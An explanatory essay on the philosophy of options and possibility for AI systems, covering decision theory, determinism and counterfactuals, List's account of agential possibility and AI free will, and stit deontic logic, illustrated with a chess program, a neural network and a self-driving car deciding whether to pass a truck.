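# What an AI system's options are: possible futures, choice and learned policies

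## What an option is, and the kinds of possibility it could rest on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose, given what it believes and values. An agent's options are the mutually exclusive things it can choose in a given situation, and it will take exactly one of them. People often judge an AI system by comparing what it did with something else it could have done, as when they complain that a self-driving car braked too late or that a language model could have refused a request. To make that comparison, we need an account of "could", and a natural place to look is possible futures, the different ways events might go on from a given moment.

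When a chess program has 30 legal moves, its code, the position and its random seed (the number that starts its random-number generator) together settle which one it will make. If it moves a knight, it will make the same move every time it runs with the same code, position and seed. Its use of random numbers doesn't change this. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* reports Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett's point that a computer's generator produces exactly the same digits each time the machine reboots. In what sense, then, are the other 29 moves options?

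The AI researcher David McAllester gave a short answer in the Computational Complexity blog post *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He wrote that "the computer could move pawn to king four" is true if "could" means that the move is a legal option for the computer. The computer has these options even if it selects among them by a deterministic calculation. A reader objected that on this account a thrown rock has options too, since it might have flown in many directions. The program McAllester described differs from a rock because it works out the consequences of individual moves before it makes one. But his definition of "could" requires only that a move be legal, and a player may not consider every legal move. Another reader, an International Master, recalled telling McAllester that he usually considered two or three moves in a position, which McAllester could not believe.

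Legality is also an unusual kind of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten everyday uses of "cannot", one of which is that you cannot castle if your king is in check. The rules of chess forbid the move, but a player can still physically pick up the king and rook, and a faulty program can still print the move.

### The action set in a formal model

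Engineers often describe a system of this sort with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has four ingredients:

- a set of states;
- for each state *s*, an action set A(*s*), which contains the actions the model allows there;
- transition probabilities p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*;
- rewards, numbers that the agent is to accumulate over time.

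"Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects them. In chess, the state is the position plus facts such as whether the king has moved. The actions are the legal moves, the transitions include the opponent's reply, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to probabilities over the actions. The chess program's policy gives the knight move probability 1 and each of the other 29 moves probability 0. Those 29 still have work to do in the mathematics. The action value q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on, and this number exists even for an action that the policy never takes. One way to state that the program chose well is

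q(*s*, knight move) ≥ q(*s*, *a*) for every *a* in A(*s*).

If we remove the 29 unplayed moves from A(*s*) because the program was never going to play them, the knight move can be compared only with itself. By this standard, every program plays perfectly in every position.

So the model needs the unplayed moves but doesn't explain where they come from. The designer supplies the action set A(*s*) before any calculation starts. In a well-known textbook example, a robot collects empty drink cans. Its action set is to search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but only to search or wait when the battery is high. The robot could drive to its charger just as well on a high battery, but the designers left that action out because it would be foolish. Their list therefore reflects their judgments about both what the robot is able to do and what is worth modelling.

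Planning programs work in the same way. According to the essay *Possibility and Could-ness*, a planning algorithm has to assume from the start that its basic actions are reachable, or it would have no paths to search. It counts anything else as reachable if some basic action leads to it. For example, if the algorithm assumes that you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, it concludes that you can break the window.

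### Two ways to represent an option

Decision theorists have two classical answers to what kind of thing an option is, one from the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) and one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1965). An example from Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows both. A walker comes across a shrub that is probably a blueberry but may be a tutsan, whose berries are poisonous. She can eat a berry or leave it. With numbers invented for the purpose, her decision looks like this:

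| | It is a blueberry (probability 0.9) | It is a tutsan (probability 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eat a berry | pleasant snack: 10 | poisoning: −100 |
| Leave it | no snack: 0 | no snack: 0 |

The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that tables of this form have been standard since Savage. The columns are states of the world, which the walker cannot control. The cells are outcomes, with a number (a utility) for how much she values each. For Savage an option is a whole row: a function *f* that assigns an outcome to every state. Its expected utility weights each outcome by the probability of its state:

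U(*f*) = Σ u(*f*(*s*)) · P(*s*)

Eating comes to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 and leaving comes to 0, so she should leave the berry.

Jeffrey has no separate category of acts. An option for him is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I eat a berry from this shrub". A proposition, on a common view, is a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be), here all the worlds in which she eats one. Its desirability is an average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂, … in which the proposition *p* could come true:

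Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*p*ᵢ) · P(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

"I eat a berry" is true whether she eats a blueberry or a tutsan. Her eating doesn't affect what grows on the shrub, so the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is again −1.

The two formulas differ when the probability of a state depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long he lives is a natural choice for the states, but smoking changes their probabilities, so Savage's theory requires different states, such as how his body is disposed to react to smoke. Jeffrey's formula can still use lifespan, because its probabilities are already conditional on the act.

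Neither theory supplies the list of options. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. With two states and three outcomes (snack, poisoning, no snack), there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions, and the walker can carry out only two of them. One of the other seven gives her a snack of blueberries even if the shrub is a tutsan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many of these functions, which Savage calls acts, don't correspond to anything an agent could choose, even in principle. Narrowing the nine functions to two requires already knowing what the walker can do.

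Jeffrey does without the invented acts, but his account depends on which propositions an agent "can make true". An option must not contain information that the agent lacks, as Schwarz's example of "I eat a blueberry" shows. If the berry is a blueberry, this proposition correctly describes something the walker can do. But the chance of poisoning, given that she eats a blueberry, is about zero, so the proposition scores 10 and beats leaving the berry, even if she is nearly certain that the shrub is a tutsan.

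Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the common practice of representing possible actions by propositions, no two of which are both true in any possible world. This makes "mutually exclusive" precise but leaves open which actions are possible, and in what sense.

### Six kinds of possibility

Philosophers distinguish several senses, and the chess program's pawn advance, one of the 29 moves it will not make, comes out differently under them.

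*Logical possibility* is the broadest kind. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. It is logically possible for the program to advance the pawn, but not to both advance the pawn and leave it where it is on the same turn.

*Metaphysical possibility* concerns how things could have been, whatever anyone knows about them. It allows for a different past and perhaps for different laws of nature. The program advances the pawn in some possible worlds, but because its code, input and seed determine its move, each of those worlds must differ from the actual one in at least one of the three or contain a hardware fault. Whether the same program could have had different code is itself a metaphysical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a wooden desk that arguably could not have been made of anything else, since a desk of another material would be a different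 desk. If code is essential to a program in the same way, a world with different code contains a different program.

Something is *nomologically possible* if the laws of nature permit it. A computer that runs this code with another seed and advances the pawn breaks no law of nature, but a computer that sends signals between its chips faster than light would break one. Some philosophers believe that the laws could not have been otherwise. If they are right, whatever is metaphysically possible is also nomologically possible.

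*Historical possibility* is narrower. Something is historically possible at a moment if it can still happen given everything that has happened up to then. After the program's first move, a different first move is no longer historically possible, although it remains metaphysically possible. Whether the pawn advance is historically possible while the program is still calculating depends on determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens later. If determinism is true, the past and the laws leave only one future, in which the program moves the knight. The same would hold for a person at the board, which is why determinism seems to threaten the idea of having options.

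Something is *epistemically possible* for a person if her evidence, combined with ideal reasoning, does not rule it out. A spectator who does not know the seed cannot rule out the pawn advance. On this definition, an engineer who has the code, the input and the seed can rule it out before she runs the program, because she is assumed to have unlimited powers of calculation, though in practice she would have to run the program to find out.

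*Agential possibility* is what is open to a system under a description that mentions its beliefs, goals and choices but leaves out its full physical state. Schwarz gives a similar account of "can". He proposes that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and that a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever she believes or wants. At a junction on a path, which way she turns depends on her beliefs and desires and the decision they lead to. The chess program's nearest equivalent to a belief is the score it gives to a position. If it had scored the pawn advance highest, it would have advanced the pawn. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the facts were different. Schwarz's account requires many such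 statements to be true of an agent, but it does not require the agent to be unpredictable, and he notes that AI researchers take it for granted that an artificial agent's actions follow from its architecture and inputs.

### Four questions for any set of options

A system's list of options can vary greatly depending on which of these senses of "possible" we use, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case.

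1. **Where do the alternatives come from?** They might come from a designer, from the rules of a game, from the laws of nature or from the system's own model of its situation. In a typical chess program a routine applies the rules to the position and lists the 30 moves.

2. **What is held fixed across them?** The position is the same for all 30 moves. Whether the code, the seed and the rest of the past also stay the same depends on the kind of possibility. Metaphysical possibility lets all of them vary. Historical possibility keeps them all. On Schwarz's account the program's scores may vary, and with them the decision.

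3. **What does the selecting?** The program searches through moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best result. The thrown rock has many directions in which it might have flown, but it contains nothing that compares them.

4. **Can the set be computed or checked?** For chess it can, and in an instant. Schwarz proposes two conditions that say what a check should look for. Under the condition he calls Ability, every option on the list must be something that an available decision would make true. A list with an illegal castling on it fails, because the program can print the move but the game will not accept it. Cover runs the other way: whatever the agent can make true must come about through the choice of some option on the list. A programmer who forgets the rule for capturing *en passant* (a special pawn capture) produces a list that fails Cover.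 Away from board games there is seldom a rulebook to settle either point, and the agent may have doubts of its own about what it is able to do.

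## A deterministic machine that could have done otherwise

The chess program from the previous section moved its knight, and its code, the position and its seed determined that it would. To say that it could still have advanced the pawn, we need a sense of "possible" that includes the pawn advance but excludes things that no chess program can do. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher List (2011) likewise says that any account of what a person can do needs a notion of possibility that is "neither too restrictive, nor too permissive".

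Metaphysical possibility is too permissive to define the machine's options. In some possible world gravity works differently and the computer floats off the desk in the middle of the game. If everything metaphysically possible for the machine counted as an option, we could criticise it for failing to float. Someone who believes that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise can rule this out, but many other possibilities would remain, including one in which the computer's memory starts out different and it prints a sonnet.

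Holding everything fixed is too restrictive. Under determinism, it leaves the knight move as the only option, and every program then plays perfectly, as we have seen. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, recounts List's further point that decision theory would become trivial, because an agent's only option has both the highest and the lowest expected utility of all its options.

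Options are usually required to be pairwise metaphysically incompossible (no two can be true together), and Kment follows this requirement, but we also need a test of each proposition by itself to decide whether it is an option. The usual requirement is met by a list with these three members: the machine moves the knight and stays on the desk, it floats one metre above the desk, and it floats two metres above the desk. Each of these excludes the other two. A list containing only the knight move also meets the requirement, since it has no pair to compare.

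### A different past or a broken law

If the pawn advance does belong on the list, we should be able to say what would have happened had the program made it. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains why this is hard under determinism. He uses the word "miracle" for any violation of the actual laws of nature. Applied to the program, his puzzle consists of four plausible claims:

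1. Had the program advanced the pawn, there would have been no miracle.
2. Had it advanced the pawn, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. Had it advanced the pawn, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been so had it advanced the pawn, then anything the two jointly necessitate would have been so too.

These claims can't all be true. If the laws are deterministic, the same initial conditions without a miracle necessitate everything that actually happens, including the knight move. Claims 1, 2 and 4 therefore imply that everything actually true would still have been true if the program had advanced the pawn, which contradicts claim 3. Giving up claim 3 is the least attractive way out, because then nothing would depend on what the program does, and all its moves would have the same value.

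Cian Dorr gives up claim 2. On his view, the universe would have been different all the way back to its beginning, though Kment points out that the differences might be very small. People sometimes reason backwards like this. Someone standing on a roof may say that if she jumped, there would be a safety net, because she doesn't want to die. But to find out what a jump would cause, we imagine the roof as it is, without a net. Gallow is interested in this causal kind of counterfactual, and the program's move doesn't seem to cause anything about the early universe.

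David Lewis rejects claim 1. As Kment describes his account, we should consider worlds that match ours until the move or shortly before it. A small miracle then occurs, perhaps a stray charge in one memory cell, after which events follow the laws again. So if the program had made another move, almost all of the past would have been the same, but a law of nature would have failed.

Both answers cause trouble for causal decision theory, which ranks options by the outcomes they would bring about. Gallow adapts an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens, and you must take one of two bets:

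| | No miracle | Miracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

Bet *a* is plainly better, but on Lewis's account causal decision theory favours *b*. If you take *a*, you win $10, but had you taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take *b*, you win $1, but had you taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. So *b* would pay $1 more in either case, although you are certain that if you take it you will win only $1. A corresponding bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's account. Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that the situations are too strange for our judgments about them to be strong evidence.

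Gallow keeps the first three claims and rejects claim 4. He represents the bet by a causal model, a set of variables with equations that say which of them influence which. Let *A* be 1 for bet *a* and 0 for bet *b*, let *M* be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if not, and let *W* be your winnings in dollars. The table then amounts to

*W* = 10*A*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *A*)(1 + 10*M*)

We work out what would have happened if you had taken *b* by changing *A* from 1 to 0 and keeping everything *A* does not influence the same. Your choice does not influence *M*, so *M* stays at 0 and *W* falls from 10 to 1. In the other bet, the same procedure keeps the initial conditions as they were, and bet *a* wins both times.

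Anyone can write down an incorrect causal model. Gallow's own example is a model in which his cutting his toenails decides a presidential election. He therefore offers a theory of when a model is correct. But even a correct model begins with a list of variables and the values each can take, so the method only compares options the modeller has already chosen. If we let *A* have a third value for levitation, the same procedure will calculate what levitating would have won.

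Another of Ahmed's bets, which Kment discusses, suggests that we can't always hold the past and the laws fixed when we compare options. Suppose you can raise your arm or keep it down. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together necessitate that you keep it down.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

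You are certain of determinism, so you know that *P* is true exactly when your arm stays down. This rules out both winning $10 and losing $10. Raising your arm loses $1 and keeping it down wins $1, so you should keep it down. If you treated *P* as something your choice cannot affect, raising your arm would look better, because it pays $9 more in each column.

Kment concludes that we should evaluate each option by assuming that it is jointly possible with the facts our decision doesn't affect. In a deterministic world, this assumption is true only of the option the agent will take, but an agent that hasn't yet decided can still make the assumption about each option in turn. This method doesn't help an engineer who already knows that the program moved the knight and wants to know what else it could have done.

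### One successor for each microstate, two for the agent

*No Easy Compatibilism* says that the usual defences of the view that agents have alternatives under determinism deny that either the past or the laws are fixed, and it presents List's theory as a newer approach. List starts by observing that determinism is a thesis about complete physical states. When we explain what agents do, we describe the agents much more coarsely, so many physical states fit the same description.

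A model with four physical states, or microstates, illustrates this. The chess program is in the agential state *A*, about to move, when the machine is in either microstate 1 or microstate 2. Microstate 1 leads to 3, and microstate 2 leads to 4.

| Microstate now | Agential state now | Next microstate | Next agential state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *A* | 3 | *B*: knight moved |
| 2 | *A* | 4 | *C*: pawn advanced |

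Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the model is deterministic. It allows two physical histories, (1, 3) and (2, 4), which differ from the start. List uses a mapping σ from each microstate to the agential state it realises: σ(1) = σ(2) = *A*, σ(3) = *B* and σ(4) = *C*. Applying σ to the two physical histories gives (*A*, *B*) and (*A*, *C*), which have the same first state but different second states. A future is agentially possible at a given time if it belongs to a history that the laws allow and that matches the actual history at the agential level up to that time. In state *A*, the knight move and the pawn advance both meet this condition.

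We can imagine that microstates 1 and 2 contain different seeds and that *A* describes only the position and the program's assessment of it. Levitation is not an option, because no microstate that realises *A* leads to it under the actual laws. Advancing the pawn requires a different microstate, and so a past that differed in its microscopic details, as on Dorr's view, but it doesn't require a miracle. If microstate 2 also led to 3, however, *A* would have only *B* as a successor and the program would have no alternative.

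List prefers this account to the older idea that an agent can do something if it would succeed when it tried. A person with a severe obsession may be unable even to try anything else, so we wouldn't say that she can do otherwise, even if she would succeed if she tried. List's account also differs from Schwarz's, which allows the agent's beliefs and desires to vary. Suppose a chess program uses no random numbers, always plays the move with the highest score, and plays a knight move instead of a pawn advance. For Schwarz, the pawn advance is available, because the program would have played it if the scores had been different. For List, it isn't available if *A* records the scores and the rule for using them, because every microstate that realises *A* then leads to the knight move.

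List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the theory to machines. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it would not perform the action, and with that state in other similar circumstances it would.

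List decides whether a system meets the conditions for free will by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. For example, people want to know why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction. An explanation based on what the car had detected and was trying to do treats stopping as something it could have done. List doesn't think that a deterministic algorithm rules this out, or that a free system has to be unpredictable. He would ascribe any free will to the whole running system, not to the computer hardware.

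The chess program largely meets two of the conditions. It has a goal, and its scores, which work much like beliefs, control its move. The second condition is harder, because it depends on how much detail we include in the description of state *A*. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List argues that the fine-grained description is not the only correct one, and that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

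### The atom and the slit

In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) accepts that List's model is coherent but doubts that it captures what we mean by "could". He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a surface with a slit in it. If an atom passes through the slit, a red light comes on. If it hits the surface, a green light comes on. Scientists watching the machine see only the lights, and differences too small for them to see determine which light comes on. The machine has the same structure as the four-state model, so when the red light comes on, List's account implies that the green light could have come on instead.

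Wright thinks it is wrong to say this about that particular atom, which was always going to pass through the slit. He then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity after its release. After recording enough firings, the scientists can tell from the reading which light will come on. He argues that once they know an atom is heading for the slit, they can no longer say the green light might come on this time.

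Wright uses the slit case to support an argument about people. You live in London, consider visiting a friend in Manchester on Saturday, and stay at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere but London. Your body therefore could not have been elsewhere, and since you cannot go to Manchester without your body, you could not have gone. The controversial step is from atoms to body, because it uses a physical fact to settle a question about an agent. Wright believes the slit case makes this step hard to resist.

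Wright also reports List's objection to an older argument that determinism rules out alternatives. List says the argument mixes physical and agential terms inside a single statement about what anyone can do, and he doubts that such statements make sense. Wright agrees, but Wright's own argument connects the physical and agential levels using only plain "if … then" sentences, a kind List accepts.

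A defender of List can reply that the detector's reading is a macroscopic fact, so two firings with different readings no longer share a macroscopic state. *A* then splits into two states, each with one successor, and List's definition implies that only one light can come on from each. This reply doesn't cover firings without a detector, where List still has to say that the other light was possible. It also implies that installing a detector can remove a possibility without changing the atom.

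Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a conclusion like Wright's with a probabilistic model that combines the two levels. When the model includes determinism at the physical level, it implies that the agent cannot do otherwise. In the four-state model, the probability of *C* given *A* might be one half, but given *A* and microstate 1 it is zero. List would say that the microstate should be left out when we ask what an agent can do, and his critics disagree.

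Wright also charges that List changes the subject. List argues that agential possibilities are real because our best theories of behaviour need them. Wright grants this but points out that those theories try to explain what people do, whereas the traditional problem is whether it is fair to hold people responsible for what they do. An anthropologist can explain a religious practice without justifying it. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility and agency both belong to the agential level, so we should look there for the facts that responsibility depends on. Wright answers that responsibility may also require something that determinism rules out, and that List's argument would succeed whether or not responsibility has this requirement.

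*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a related objection about machines, arguing that List's three conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention. A developer who called that free will could blame the system for harms that are the developer's responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful with the words "free will", but it is a weaker objection to List's account of alternatives, because we can ask whether a program chose the best of its moves without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

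### A network with nothing hidden

An engineer can read every weight in a neural network (the numbers that training has adjusted), along with its input and its seed, whereas nobody can know the complete physical state of a person's brain. She is always in the position of Wright's scientists with their detector, so she needs a reason to leave any of this out of her description. Knowles argues that the reason can't be ignorance. If we left out details only because we couldn't keep track of them, our freedom would disappear as our knowledge improved.

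A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0, so many physical states realise the same pattern of bits, as List's theory requires. But engineers design the circuit so that all of those states lead to the same next pattern. In the four-state model, this would mean that microstates 1 and 2 both lead to 3. So a digital machine that works properly can have two agential futures only if its agential state leaves out some of the bits.

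Suppose that a chess network gives the knight move a probability of 0.7, the pawn advance 0.2, a bishop move 0.1 and everything else 0. A random-number generator then picks the move. The number of alternatives depends on what we leave out:

| Included in the description | Left out | Moves still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position, weights and seed | Nothing | The knight move |
| Position and weights | Seed | Knight, pawn and bishop moves |
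| Position and network design | Weights and seed | Perhaps all 30 legal moves |

Two points favour the middle row. The seed is separate from the weights, so the engineer can change only the seed and watch the network play the pawn advance. The row's description also explains the usual result well, since the network played the knight because it strongly favours that move, and it would have done so with most seeds. But the description explains the bishop move badly, because the engineer has to mention the seed to say why the network played a move it chooses one time in ten. List could reply that we should pick the level that best explains the network's behaviour as a whole, rather than a new level for each move. Even so, if the network always plays its favourite move, the seed has no effect and the middle row contains only the knight move.

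Knowles finds two problems with List's choice of what to hold fixed. First, List holds fixed only macroscopic facts, but microscopic ones sometimes matter to what a person can do. Whether you can bend a piece of shiny metal with your teeth depends on whether it has the microscopic properties of gold. Second, List holds fixed all the macroscopic facts, including the agent's own preferences. If someone discovered psychological laws that predicted every human choice, then on List's account people would have no alternatives. Knowles doubts that behavioural scientists would have any reason to dread the discovery. List's account also implies that a network would have fewer options the better an engineer could predict its moves from its goals and beliefs.

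Knowles proposes holding fixed everything about the situation, down to the microscopic details, except the agent's will, meaning its desires, values, character and intentions. In his example, the flavours on sale at an ice cream van determine a man called Freddy's options, and Freddy's tastes help determine which one he picks. This is easy to apply to an ordinary chess program. If we hold fixed the board, the hardware and the time on the clock, but not the scoring rule, all 30 moves are open. A trained network is harder to divide this way because it may have no separate scoring rule. The same weights can serve both to recognise a position and to judge how good it is. Knowles counts a person's speed at mathematics as part of the external situation and her values as part of her will, and an engineer would have to find a similar division in the network's weights before applying his account to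 it.

So the engineer can justify leaving things out if she names the part she lets vary and explains why her question concerns it. She should let the seed vary if she wants to know how often the network blunders, and the weights if she wants to know whether more training would have helped, but neither choice gives her the only correct list of what the network could have done.

### Action in a row of cells

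Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, makes the choice of what may vary an explicit part of the theory. He asks what could make one region of a universe an agent when the same laws hold everywhere in it. He uses multivariate Markov chains as simple universes. These are systems of many variables whose present values determine either their next values or the probabilities of those values. They include cellular automata, in which every cell of a grid follows the same rule.

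Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in space and time, such as particular values in particular cells over several steps. Anyone who uses the theory first specifies which patterns count as entities, and these form the entity set. An entity acts at a given step if a different entity from the set could have occupied its place, with the rest of the system unchanged, and then continued differently.

A row of five cells is enough to try this out. Each cell is empty or holds a right-mover, a left-mover or a stone. At every step, a right-mover moves one cell right, a left-mover moves one cell left and a stone stays where it is. At step 0, cell 3 holds a right-mover and the other cells are empty. The table shows what the right-mover does, and what a left-mover or a stone would have done in its place.

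| In cell 3 at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-mover | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
| Left-mover | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
| Stone | Cell 3 | Cell 3 |

Suppose the entity set contains the paths of right-movers and left-movers. A left-mover could have stood in cell 3 with the other four cells still empty, and it would have gone to cell 2. The right-mover therefore acts at step 0. If we remove the left-movers from the set, only a right-mover can stand in cell 3, and it always goes to cell 4, so the right-mover no longer acts. The rule and the course of events are the same in both cases.

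If we add stones to the first set, a stone also acts, because it stays in cell 3 where a left-mover would have gone to cell 2. Acting alone doesn't make the stone an agent, since Biehl also requires agents to perceive and pursue goals. He leaves the definition of a goal to later work. He suggests that the entity set should contain the patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, as the parts of a living body do. He notes that soap bubbles also have this property.

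The definition avoids both of the original problems. Every alternative has to obey the automaton's rule, which excludes impossible behavior such as levitating, and a deterministic rule still allows action because the entity itself can vary. But a left-mover that goes to cell 2 is a different entity from the right-mover, so it may not show what the right-mover could have done. Whether the chess program acts depends on how similar the replacements are. If the entity set contains only this code with this seed, the program doesn't act when it moves its knight. If the set also contains copies with other seeds, the program acts as long as one of them would have made a different move. If the set contains every program that fits in the computer's memory, even a program that can only resign acts when it resigns, because another program could have played on.

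## A self-driving car that chooses among histories

Biehl compares an entity with others that could have stood in its place, whereas stit logic keeps the agent and its past fixed and compares the ways events could continue. In this formal theory of historical possibility, an agent's choice rules out some of the remaining futures. The name is short for "seeing to it that", which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 as a standard form for statements about what agents do. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu set out the full theory in *Facing the Future* (2001). In the same year, John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* added an account of what agents ought to do, and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars.

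### Six histories and two actions

Suppose a self-driving car is nearing its highway exit behind a slow truck. The car can pull out to pass the truck or stay behind it. A van is coming up in the next lane, and its driver can slow down or hold her speed. The table lists six ways things could go, with invented values for how good each one is. The example is modelled on one in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020).

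| History | Car | Van's driver | What follows | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *h*₁ | Pulls out | Eases off | The car passes the truck, moves back in and takes its exit | 6 |
| *h*₂ | Pulls out | Eases off | The car passes the truck, stays out and misses its exit | 2 |
| *h*₃ | Pulls out | Holds her speed | The van brakes and stops short of the car | 1 |
| *h*₄ | Pulls out | Holds her speed | The van brakes, skids and hits the car | −100 |
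| *h*₅ | Stays | Eases off | The car follows the truck to the exit | 7 |
| *h*₆ | Stays | Holds her speed | The van goes past and the car follows the truck to the exit | 7 |

Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each point in the tree is a *moment*, which has one past but may have several futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, and each row of the table summarises one. Let *m* be the moment at which the car and the van's driver act. *H*ₘ is the set of all histories that pass through *m*, here *h*₁ to *h*₆. A history in which the car took another road an hour earlier is not in *H*ₘ, even if the car could easily have taken that road.

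*Choice* divides *H*ₘ into the actions open to an agent at *m*. The car has two:

- Pull out = {*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄}
- Stay = {*h*₅, *h*₆}

An action is therefore the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has taken it. The actions form a partition, so every history belongs to exactly one of them. They resemble Jeffrey's options, since each is a proposition the car can make true.

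*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) sets out two constraints on *choice*. One is that an agent cannot choose between histories that have not yet divided. *h*₁ and *h*₂ do not divide until a later moment *m*′, after the car has pulled out and the driver has eased off, when the car either moves back in or stays out. The car therefore cannot choose *h*₁ over *h*₂ at *m*, even if its planning software has already scheduled the move back in, because it has not yet carried out that plan.

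The other constraint is that different agents' choices at the same moment are independent. For every combination of actions, one for each agent, there must be at least one history in which they all occur. All four combinations appear in the table. If we deleted *h*₆, the car could force the driver to ease off by staying behind the truck. The constraint covers only simultaneous choices, so the car, by pulling out, can still limit what the driver can do a second later.

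### What the car sees to

The logic's basic operator is named after Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar one in 1968. We write [car *cstit*: *A*] for "the car sees to it that *A*". This formula is true on a history *h* at *m* if *A* is true on every history in the action that contains *h*.

Let *A* be "the van does not hit the car", which is false only on *h*₄. If the car stays, it sees to it that *A*, because *A* is true on both *h*₅ and *h*₆. If the car pulls out, it does not see to it that *A*, even on *h*₃, because pulling out could also have led to *h*₄. There is no collision on *h*₃ because the van's tyres happen to grip.

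Under the Chellas operator, an agent also sees to things that would have happened anyway. If the truck keeps to its lane on all six histories, then the car sees to it that the truck keeps to its lane, whatever the car does. Horty and Belnap's *deliberative* operator, written *dstit*, avoids this by also requiring that *A* be false on at least one history in *H*ₘ. By staying, the car deliberately sees to it that there is no collision, since a collision was possible at *m*, but it never deliberately sees to it that the truck keeps to its lane.

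This operator can apply to something that doesn't deliberate, because its definition doesn't mention beliefs, goals or comparing alternatives. A modeller could list a tossed coin as an agent with two actions, one containing the histories in which it lands heads and the other those in which it lands tails. If the coin landed heads, it would count as deliberately seeing to it that it lands heads. So we have to decide which things are agents before we can use the logic.

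The car can ensure *A* at *m* if it sees to it that *A* on some history in *H*ₘ. People who say, after *h*₄, that the car could have avoided the collision might mean that the van could have stopped in time, as on *h*₃, or that the car had an action that guaranteed there would be no collision. Both are true here, but only the second is a reason to criticise the car.

All of this requires several histories to pass through *m*. If there were only one, anything true on it would be true on all of *H*ₘ, and the car would never deliberately see to anything. Belnap, Perloff and Xu thought the branches were real, and their book's subtitle refers to "our indeterminist world". Engineers need only a model that branches. It may branch because it leaves out details that would settle what happens next, as in List's theory.

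### Which action dominates

Horty's theory of obligation uses the values in the table, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that everyone on the road shares them. The theory compares the car's actions separately for each thing the other agents might do.

| | The driver eases off | The driver holds her speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull out | 6 or 2 | 1 or −100 |
| Stay | 7 | 7 |

One action *dominates* another if, in every column, its worst value is at least as high as the other's best, and the reverse is not true. Staying dominates pulling out. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it, so staying is the car's only optimal action. The car *ought* to see to it that *A* if every optimal action guarantees *A*. Staying guarantees that there is no collision, so the car ought to see to it that there is no collision.

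By the same definition, the car ought to see to everything else that is true on both *h*₅ and *h*₆. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a limit on the motor's energy consumption. If every optimal history stays within the limit, the car has an obligation to stay within it, even if nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

Obligations can also arise from earlier mistakes. Suppose the car pulls out anyway and the driver eases off. At *m*′ the car can reach *h*₁, worth 6, or *h*₂, worth 2, so it now ought to move back in. The ordinary logic of necessity cannot represent this well, because in that logic whatever is necessary is true. If we read "the car ought to stay" as "necessarily, the car stays", then a car that ought to stay but pulls out is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

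Dominance often doesn't settle what the car should do. Suppose passing the truck saves time, so *h*₁ is worth 9 instead of 6. Pulling out can now lead to something better than staying if the driver eases off, so neither action dominates the other and both are optimal. Since pulling out could end in a collision, the car no longer has an obligation to avoid one. This would still be true if the collision were worth minus a million, or if the driver almost never eased off.

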